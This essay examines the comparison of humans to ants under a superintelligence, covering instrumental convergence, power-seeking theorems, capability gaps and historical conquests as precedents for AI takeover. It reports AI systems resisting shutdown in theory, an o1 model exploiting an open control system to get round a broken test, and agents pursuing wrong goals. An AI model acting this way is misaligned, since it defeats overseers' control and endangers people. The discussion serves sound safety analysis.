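# Humans as ants to a superintelligence, and whether brain-computer interfaces could close the gap

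## The ant comparison and the argument it stands for

The ant comparison is the claim that a very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could one day treat people the way builders treat ants on a building site. The builders have nothing against the ants, but the nest is where the foundations need to go, so the ants die. The physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris have used versions of it to explain how a machine could destroy humanity without malice.

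The superintelligence in this comparison is a machine that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It need not be conscious or have a body. The hope is for alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Alignment is harder to define than it sounds, and Conitzer shows why by asking what would have counted as success if ants had been able to align humans with ant interests. He works through a series of imaginary memoirs by ant-aligned humans, one of whom is building a bridge for the colony, and finds no completely satisfactory answer.

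A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain into a computer, writes signals into the brain, or both. Musk, who co-founded the BCI company Neuralink, sees BCIs as a way for people to avoid becoming like ants to a superintelligence.

### Where the comparison comes from

Hawking's version of the ant comparison is probably the best known. In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, a teacher of AI asked him whether his warnings really concerned evil machines. The teacher's classes always ended up having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation", but the teacher thought the real danger lay in complicated code that behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking replied that the media often misrepresent the worry, and wrote that "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A highly competent AI would be very good at achieving its goals,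 he wrote, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match theirs. He compared this to running a hydroelectric project with an anthill in the region to be flooded, where the project would go ahead despite the ants. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduced the answers on 12 October on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group that Tegmark co-founded and Hawking advised.

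Tegmark's version appeared the same month, in an interview with the columnist David Pogue published as Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He asked Pogue whether he would stomp on an ant on the sidewalk just for kicks, and Pogue said no. Tegmark then asked him to imagine that he was in charge of a hydroelectric plant and, just before turning the water on, found an anthill in the middle of the flood zone. The two passages are too alike for coincidence, but neither names a source, so it is unclear which man thought of the dam. Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), repeats his passage almost word for word, as the extract in World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* shows.

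Other people had used the ant comparison before either of them. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had asked in an interview that March whether people would be the gods, the family pets or "ants that get stepped on", a line Entis quoted in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*. A blogger who used the analogy in *Ants and the Superintelligence* (2016) had first seen it in "The AI Revolution", Tim Urban's long popular essay from early 2015. The building-site version seems to go back at least to 2013, when Ross Andersen wrote an essay in the magazine Aeon about a group of thinkers preparing for machines that surpass humanity. In that essay Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Oxford, remarked that builders take no account of the ant colonies in the ground, and that a superintelligence might take no more account of people. io9's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity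 than an asteroid* printed the passage in which Andersen warns readers against imagining an AI as a super-smart version of themselves.

Earlier versions of the comparison used other animals. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis wrote in 1989 that humans have no qualms about killing mosquitoes or cattle because they regard them as so inferior. In the published article, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) imagined machines that rewrite themselves, lose whatever sympathy for people they began with, and respond to a shortage of materials by removing the inferior species that consumes the most.

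The ant comparison appears in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), about half a century before the first electronic computers. In the chapter "The Man on Putney Hill" (Standard Ebooks edition), a soldier who has survived the Martian invasion tells the narrator that it was never a war, any more than there is war between men and ants. He says ants build cities and have wars and revolutions until men want them out of the way, "and then they go out of the way". He adds that humans are of some use to the Martians as food, a qualification that the AI versions drop.

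Musk compared people to cats before he compared them to ants. On 1 June 2016 he told the Code Conference, a technology event in California, that people would fall far behind any AI that kept advancing. Even in the benign case, he said, they would be "like a pet, or a house cat", according to Trusted Reviews' *Elon Musk's maddest predictions*.

By April 2018, Musk had switched to ants for his comparison. *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reported that he promoted Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* that month. In the film, Musk says that an AI will destroy humanity as a matter of course if humanity happens to be in the way of its goal. SmartCompany quoted what he says next: "we don't hate ants, we're just building a road, and so, goodbye anthill." The physicist Michio Kaku had earlier described an anthill beside a ten-lane highway, but his point was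 that people might fail to recognise an advanced alien civilisation next door.

The journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Musk for The New York Times' *Elon Musk* (2020). According to Tony's transcript in *Elon Musk Podcast*, she recalled that he had spoken of house cats when they met years before, and had switched to anthills at a later meeting in his office. She didn't date the office meeting, so he may have been using ants before the film. Musk repeated his example of the road and the anthill, then added a caution that people who quote him tend to leave out: "It's a risk not a prediction."

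Harris (2016) gave the fullest statement of the ant comparison in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. He gave it after Musk had compared people to cats but before Musk compared them to ants. Harris said that people do not hate ants and sometimes take pains not to harm them, stepping over them on the sidewalk. But when ants get in the way of a serious goal, such as putting up a building like the one he was speaking in, people annihilate them "without a qualm". Harris feared that machines might treat people with similar disregard, whether or not the machines were conscious.

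### The argument in five premises

Behind the dam, the road and the building stands an argument that needs no ants. It runs as follows.

1. The machine's goals give people no weight.
2. The machine is far more capable than people.
3. The machine's projects use what people need to live.
4. People have nothing that the machine would rather trade for than take.
5. People cannot stop the machine.

If all five hold, the machine displaces or kills people as a side effect of doing something else. The dam example meets all five conditions. The engineer has no interest in ants, has machinery that no colony could match, and needs the valley where they nest. The ants have nothing to trade that the engineer wants, and they cannot stop the flooding.

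Premise 1 describes goal indifference, which means having goals that give human welfare no weight, positive or negative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, described this indifference in a line that Arc magazine quotes. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Hawking's short answer to why anyone should expect such goals was that a designed machine can in principle have any goals, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to survive and to acquire resources.

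The comparison doesn't require complete indifference. Harris's pedestrian cares about ants enough to step over them, but not nearly enough to move a building. Whether the ants are spared depends on how much people care about them relative to the effort of sparing them. A machine that cared very slightly about people might therefore still flood the valley if the valley were valuable enough to it, and might leave people alone if avoiding them took almost no effort. Harris made a stronger claim, that with machines so much more competent than people, "the slightest divergence" between their goals and human ones could be fatal. The ants on the sidewalk are, if anything, evidence against that claim, since human goals are about as different from ants' goals as goals can be, and most ants come to no harm.

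The capability gap in premise 2 is the difference between what machines and people can achieve, in speed, numbers and quality of thought. The gap alone does no damage. A far more capable machine whose goal was human flourishing would be an enormous benefit, which is why Hawking expected its arrival to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. But the gap makes the later premises easier to believe, because a more capable machine can take on larger projects, needs less human help, and is harder to stop. *Machines making people look like ants*, a Vancouver Is Awesome newspaper column about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, said the United Nations and the White House would have about as much ability to bargain as a child's ant farm on its way to the dump.

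Premise 3 has to claim more than the ant comparison shows. A reservoir drowns the colonies in one valley, but ants survive elsewhere. To end humanity, the machine's projects must reach nearly everywhere that people live, or use up something they all depend on, such as farmland or breathable air. Wells's soldier saw this difficulty. He says people might pull through if they were the size of ants, but their ships, cities and railways are too bulky to escape notice. He is right that a civilisation is a larger obstacle than a nest, which supports premise 3, but it is also better able to defend itself, which weakens premise 5.

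People seldom ask whether premise 4 is true even of ants. Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts lists useful jobs that ants could do for humans if the two could reach an agreement. Premise 5 is the easiest to overlook, because nobody telling the story imagines that the ants might win.

An analogy can illustrate these premises but cannot prove them. The history of people and ants does show that a stronger party can wipe out a weaker one without hostility, which answers the objection that a machine must turn evil before it becomes dangerous. But we need evidence about machines and people to determine whether a future machine would have goals like a builder's, or whether people would have as little bargaining power as ants. The choice of animal also assumes the size of the gap without argument or measurement. De Garis said that people would seem to the machines as mice seem to us. Hawking wrote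 that machine intelligence might exceed ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

Another difference between the two cases favours people. Ants had no part in making the engineer, whereas people will build the first superintelligence, or at least the machines that build it, and can try to give it goals that include them. De Garis's reply was that nobody could be sure a machine that kept redesigning itself would keep its original attitudes. This assumes that the machine would experiment on its own goals more or less at random. Someone who thinks a machine would protect its original goals has less reason to fear this drift, and more reason to worry about getting the goals right the first time.

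### Pets, gorillas and horses

Replacing the ant with another animal changes the argument's premises. An owner keeps a pet because the owner likes it, so the pet comparison denies premise 1. In March 2015, according to Sophos' *Will artificial intelligence keep humans as pets?* (2015), Wozniak feared that computers would get rid of slow humans to run companies more efficiently, and wondered whether smart machines would treat him as a pet. By June, according to Snyder's *Apple’s co-founder* (2015), he found the idea comforting. He expected the machines to be clever enough to look after people, and had begun feeding his own dog filet steak on the principle of doing unto others, as ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reported. Gorillas get less affection than pets but more room. In the Axios interview *Elon Musk*, Musk said that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter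 than the other primates, it pushed them into very small habitats. Those that remain survive at human discretion, because some people care about them and nobody has yet wanted all of their forest. The horse, which the economist Wassily Leontief compared with human workers in the 1980s, differs on premise 4. For centuries horses had something to offer, and their owners fed and bred them in return. Then engines did the work more cheaply, and the number of horses collapsed. In this comparison, people begin with plenty to trade and lose it gradually, rather than on a single day as in the dam example.

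If the danger lies in premise 2, the obvious remedy is to raise human capability until the gap closes. Musk proposed using a BCI to do this in the same conversation in which he brought up the cats. Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)* quotes him as saying that with a fast enough link between brain and computer, "you're no longer a house cat".

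## Why a powerful machine might not care what happens to people

Hawking's short answer about where dangerous goals would come from combines two theses from the philosophy of AI, which Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The first concerns whether a superintelligence could be indifferent to people (premise 1), and the second concerns why an indifferent one would take what people need (premise 3).

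### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined the orthogonality thesis as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could use that skill to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and the skill itself gives it no reason to prefer the cure. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

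Many people first object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong, and so wouldn't do it. Bostrom's reply draws on David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire to go with it. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner, and would presumably schedule painful dental work for Tuesdays. So even if full rationality rules out some goals, a machine could have those goals and still be good at planning, which is what would make it dangerous.

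The thesis shows only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. Engineers do not choose goals at random, and Bostrom accepted that competent designers might give a machine the goal they intended, or that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. To argue that indifference is also likely, he added that simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human values. That was a natural assumption in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing the goal line by line, but it is less obvious for systems that learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

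### From a harmless goal to land, energy and matter

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described "drives", tendencies that will be present in advanced AI unless explicitly counteracted. His example was a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference transcript, he pointed out that a robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so a robot that plans ahead has a reason to stop them. He also expected it to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes the same robot seeking computing power, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

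Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals, which are sought because they help with almost any other goal. These are staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for such goals because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file their tax returns, he wrote, but they file them because not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else they want.

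Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, a task that never ends. More processors produce more digits, and processors need metal, silicon, electricity and space. At first the machine might simply buy these things. With good enough technology, though, it could turn almost any matter into processors and almost any sunlight into power, so its work would be limited only by how much of each it could get. Farmland would be useful to it because the land is flat, sunny and already cleared, and the people living there might try to switch the machine off. It could therefore have reasons to take their land and stop them from interfering without having any opinion about them. Bostrom noted that human beings might be threats, and that they "certainly constitute physical resources".

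A modest goal limits the machine less than one might expect. A machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it can raise its expected success a little by checking again with better instruments. Bostrom thought this could go on without limit if the machine could keep checking without giving up anything it cared about, though even a slight preference for stopping would end the process. Likewise, a machine that cared only about its home planet could still harvest the rest of the solar system for defences and computers to protect it.

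Bostrom hedged all of this more than people who quote him usually do. Expansion might not be worth the effort for a machine that has no easy way to gather and convert materials, and equally powerful rivals might already have taken the resources. The alarming version of the argument applies to a superintelligence that nobody can oppose, so it assumes much of premises 2 and 5.

### The power-seeking theorems

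Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace these stories with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward. In that total, each reward is multiplied by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step it is delayed.

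They defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

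A small example shows why options matter, without assuming that the machine has any particular goal. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. A machine that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one draw, which is 1/2. A machine that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

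The main theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions, which they measure by counting the ways the same rewards can be assigned to different outcomes. Suppose a machine can end up shut down, in room A or in room B, and the three outcomes carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms is best in the other four. If there were 999 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one order in a thousand. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a large class of environments, including one with the rules of the video game Pac-Man but without its scoring. If Pac-Man walks into a ghost, he is stuck on the "game over" screen, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive.

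The proofs apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, but real systems don't follow optimal policies or operate in such worlds. More importantly for the ant argument, Turner and colleagues proved that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjectured that they tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They also acknowledged that designers usually try to choose good rewards, which makes some orderings more likely than others.

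### What survives the objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this last admission means the theorems can't serve as a forecast. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reassigning the values among them would favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

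He makes the same point with a fix for the shutdown problem that he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a huge network of states in which the machine only counts sheep, and which it can never leave. By the theorems, most reward functions now favour Dreamland over staying active. I think anyone who reads the theorems as probabilities must then accept either that the danger has an absurdly easy solution, or that any sensible machine would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

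Thorstad also separates three claims: that power would be useful to a machine, that the machine would pursue it, and that the machine would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would be useful to him, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of people abroad. Both examples show that an agent can find something useful without doing whatever it takes to get it. But in both, the restraint comes from caring about others, and premise 1 is that the machine doesn't care about them.

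In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow takes the supposition more literally and imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires about how the whole world might go. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action. If all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the delivery.

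When Sia has more than two options, Gallow does find her biased towards acts that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, or open up more choices later. In his simplest case, Sia can keep her desires and then pick the outcome she prefers from two, or change her desires and get one fixed outcome. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three, because the better of two draws usually beats a single draw, as in the theorems.

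These biases fall far short of a plan to seize the planet. A bias towards having further choices does not even imply a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines offering Sia either a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette, after which, if she lives, she gets the same choice again. Random desires will usually favour roulette, because many more possible plans begin with it. Southan, Ward and Semler doubt even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

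But Gallow's result depends on Sia being very strange. She may have strong desires about any detail of history, including whether she leaves people alone, and she is as likely to favour leaving them alone as not. A machine built to increase something measurable, such as profit or the number of problems solved, would have much more structured desires. More energy and computing power would help with nearly all such goals, and Bostrom's argument would hold for any of them that had no upper limit and gave no weight to people.

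Yudkowsky expects companies to build machines of that kind. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he imagines an AI that escapes to the woods with one solar panel and bothers nobody. He writes that its makers would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training would leave a machine with a jumble of goals, and that one open-ended goal among them would be enough to make a little more energy always worth having. The worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about engineering and commerce that the theorems do not establish. Gallow concludes that finding out what goals future systems will have takes empirical work.

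### Whether a little concern would be enough

Complete indifference is an extreme case, and one might hope that a machine with the whole solar system to use would leave Earth alone anyway. Yudkowsky wrote his piece against this hope. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R at a distance d, so it catches πR² out of a sphere of area 4πd², a share of (R/2d)². With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose at least that much income by leaving a gap for Earth. (A real gap would have to let out more light than Earth receives, because the Sun is wider than a point.)

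Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare the money, but that doesn't mean he will send it. He might if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky's point is that the wanting matters and the size of the fortune hardly does. (Nor does he think that people could buy the sunlight, for reasons that belong with the question of trade.)

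The same arithmetic shows how much a machine would have to value people's survival to spare them. Suppose it values its own project at 1 if it uses everything it controls, and gives people's survival a small extra weight w. If sparing people takes a share c of its resources, it will spare them whenever w is greater than c. An indifferent machine has a w of zero, so it won't spare them however small c is. But if c is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a weight of one part in a billion is enough.

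The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for this reply in a long exchange with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. People kill cows to get things they want, Christiano said, but they would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. He thought it fairly plausible that AI would be at least slightly kind in the same way.

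Much of the argument was about an even smaller share, a trillionth of the Sun's output. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would take about 450 times that much, but a trillionth would be more than enough to power human bodies. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone going, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 500 times that. If a machine had 500 stars, a trillionth of their combined output would also cover Earth's sunlight.

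Soares granted that people alive at the time would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way. But the AI might care faintly about something that only resembles human welfare, such as recordings of people laughing, and then spending the trillionth wouldn't help people. Sparing people may also require the AI to give up more than sunlight. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real problem for the first. That raises c, although the machine could also deal with the problem by keeping people alive and away from computers, much as people keep gorillas in reserves.

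Christiano put the chance of death at around 50% if a misaligned AI took control, but he thought indifference accounted for only a minority of that risk. A machine that cared a little might still kill people in a war for control, fail to agree with other machines on sparing them, or have preferences about people that were incompatible with keeping them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. They allow that survival is possible, but *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares counting on it to drinking poison in the hope of a miracle cure.

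### How real ants have fared

Human treatment of ants is a rough test of what indifference does in practice. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or about 2.5 million for every person. Ants are still among the most numerous animals on land after thousands of years of people building dams, roads and buildings, which makes them a doubtful example of how the weak fare under indifference.

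Kindness explains very little of why ants survive. Harris's pedestrian steps over an ant because it takes him no effort, so a tiny w is enough, but most ants are never in a pedestrian's path. They survive because people have no use for most of the ground they live in, and clearing it would take effort for no reward. Soares similarly says that one big reason people haven't taken cows apart for materials is that nobody yet knows how to reassemble the materials into anything more useful.

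The survival of ants is therefore good evidence that indifference and a huge capability gap are not enough to cause extinction, and that the argument depends heavily on premise 3. It is weak evidence that people would be safe, because ants have been protected by the limited reach of human projects, while the machine calculating pi would keep extending its reach for as long as that produced more digits.

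### What current systems show

Some behaviour of existing AI systems fits the theory. Yudkowsky cites a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Its task was to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but a fault in the test had prevented the software from starting. The model searched the network, found a control system that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software with an instruction to print the text. This is the kind of instrumental reasoning Omohundro described, but it is not evidence of indifference to people, because nobody was at risk of being hurt.

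Smaller systems have learned the wrong goals. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. He thinks such failures are much less likely in language models, which learn from text covering nearly all of human knowledge. He illustrates this with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, it refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and avoid unnecessary harm.

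That answer counts against an old picture of AI, in which a machine takes an instruction literally because it doesn't understand what the speaker left unsaid. Training on human text seems to teach a model much of this understanding. It is harder to tell whether training also makes the model care about people. Under Bostrom's thesis, a machine could understand morality perfectly and be unmoved by it, and a model has nothing at stake when it answers a hypothetical question.

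Good behaviour from a weak system is also only slight evidence that it cares about people, however good the test questions are. Bostrom's pi machine would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits, and would stop once destroying them produced more. While it was weak, it would behave the same way as a machine that cared about people.

Even if later systems have alien motives, people might be able to rely on them to refuse power. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work. But he calls relying on such refusals from machines smarter than people "extremely dangerous", and wants any such period to be short.

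## How far above people a machine could be

Hawking compared people to snails and de Garis compared them to mice, but neither explained what the machines would be better at. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could surpass people. It could think faster than they do, it could consist of a great many minds working together, or it could think better than any human.

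### Speed and numbers

A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. Bostrom compared the hardware of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, 10 million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, and optical signals between processors can travel about 2.5 million times as fast. At 10 million times human speed, a century of thinking would take a little over five minutes.

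Clock speeds exaggerate how much faster machines think than people, though, because the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons work at the same time, and a large language model performs many billions of operations to produce each word. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that current agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. This is partly because they often write code in one go, where a person would keep revising it.

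The second form, collective superintelligence, depends on numbers and organisation. Anyone who has one good AI system can run as many copies as the hardware allows. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many copies that will be. It takes projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of the fast memory that limits AI chip production, works out how many chips that memory would supply, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best models of autumn 2026, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so 1.9 billion of them would put in the hours of about 8 billion full-time workers, compared with the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

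Better chips and software also make it possible to run more agents with the same amount of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

Adding workers speeds up some tasks more than others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, a model made by Anthropic, coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. If 1,000 of them ran the whole time, they worked 192,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work for one programmer. Programmers can split an operating system into parts, but many tasks don't divide so well. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding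 a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one.

Science may be an example of this. One commenter on the guide used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew. The commenter blamed limited attention, since nobody can read more than a small fraction of what other scientists publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The explanation matters because copies of a machine that could share memories directly would have much less trouble keeping up with one another, but they would have no more easy discoveries left to make than people do.

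### Quality

A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, no matter how many of them try or how long they take. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals, and to the one between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. Nobody knows how to measure the gap, because doubling the quality of a machine's thought has no clear meaning, unlike doubling its speed.

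Yet the ant comparison depends on quality. The engineer is above the ants because he can think about things that no ant can. Ants vastly outnumber people, but that doesn't help them, and neither would speed, because an ant that thought a million times faster still wouldn't know what a dam was. The most impressive figures for machines are for speed and number of copies, and they don't show that a machine could think about things that no person can.

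Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence can lead to the others. A fast enough mind, or a large enough group of minds, could do the research needed to build a better mind. This makes a gap in quality more plausible, but the argument holds only if minds much better than human ones are possible and such research can find them.

### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a gap like the one between ants and people could open above people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. He argues that people are similarly universal in what they can explain. Because they can invent new explanations, criticise them and write them down, they could come to understand anything that any mind could explain, using notes and computers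 where memory runs out. He thinks that believing a superintelligence could understand truths that people never could is much like believing in the supernatural. A machine could still have more speed and memory, but he thinks people could add those to themselves.

If he is right, people would not be to a superintelligence what ants are to people. People, unlike ants, can explain things, so they could in principle follow whatever the machine was doing and why.

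The doubtful step in Deutsch's argument is the one from computers to people. A person with a pencil could, in principle, carry out every calculation in a language model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour). But at one operation a second, each word would take over 60,000 years, and the person would understand nothing of the resulting text. So being able to run any program doesn't guarantee being able to understand it. Deutsch also has to assume that human creativity has no built-in limit, which nobody has proved.

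Even if people can understand everything, they can still lose to a machine. A grandmaster can lose to a chess program, then study the game and see why every move the program made was good. The best programs have ratings roughly 700 points above those of the best human players. The two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable, but under the standard formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent would be expected to score less than 2% of the available points.

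In a similar case from mathematics, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Someone reading full-time at ten seconds a line would need about 24 years for the first version and five weeks for the second. Deutsch could fairly point out that a person can read the shorter version, but a machine produced it, and five weeks could be far too long in a conflict.

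### Small advantages and large conquests

People have also conquered other people without any difference in quality of mind. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecasting project, discussed both men in the essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), along with Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with better, but not hugely better, technology and cunning than its opponents can sometimes take over a large region quickly. The invaders knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves.

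Kokotajlo warned that he was no historian, and *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), by the historian Matthew Restall, gives reasons for caution. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs made up most of the force that besieged Tenochtitlan. Smallpox had already killed many of the defenders, including an emperor. Pizarro arrived as an Inca civil war was ending. Restall also points out that the conquerors wrote many of the early accounts themselves, to win rewards from the Spanish crown, and that large areas stayed outside Spanish control long after the supposed conquest. There is also a selection effect, because people remember the expeditions that worked. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived.

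So the conquests are weaker evidence than they first seem of what a few clever people can do alone. They are still good evidence that a group can bring down a state without being as far above it as a builder is above an ant. People who already hated the Aztecs found Cortés worth joining, and their help made up for most of what he lacked. A machine with a modest lead over people might find human allies in the same way.

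### What thinking can't hurry

Perhaps intelligence brings less power than the argument assumes. Suppose a fraction f of the time in a project goes on thinking, and the rest goes on waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits. If the thinking becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up 90% of the time, then even a machine that thinks a million times faster finishes the project just under ten times sooner. If it takes up half, the gain is just under two.

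Experiments also get harder as a field matures. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple, and the work won a Nobel Prize. Some years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking graphene and another material in layers, placing wires in very specific positions, and then destroying the base underneath while keeping every surface smooth. A machine would have to work with the same materials. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a related complaint by JS Denain and Anson Ho that forecasts of futuristic technology often rely only on AI becoming more capable, without seriously examining how hard the technology is to build.

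Institutions take time to change, too. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote reproduced in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg argue that economic transformation depends both on how skilled each agent is and on whether agents can coordinate.

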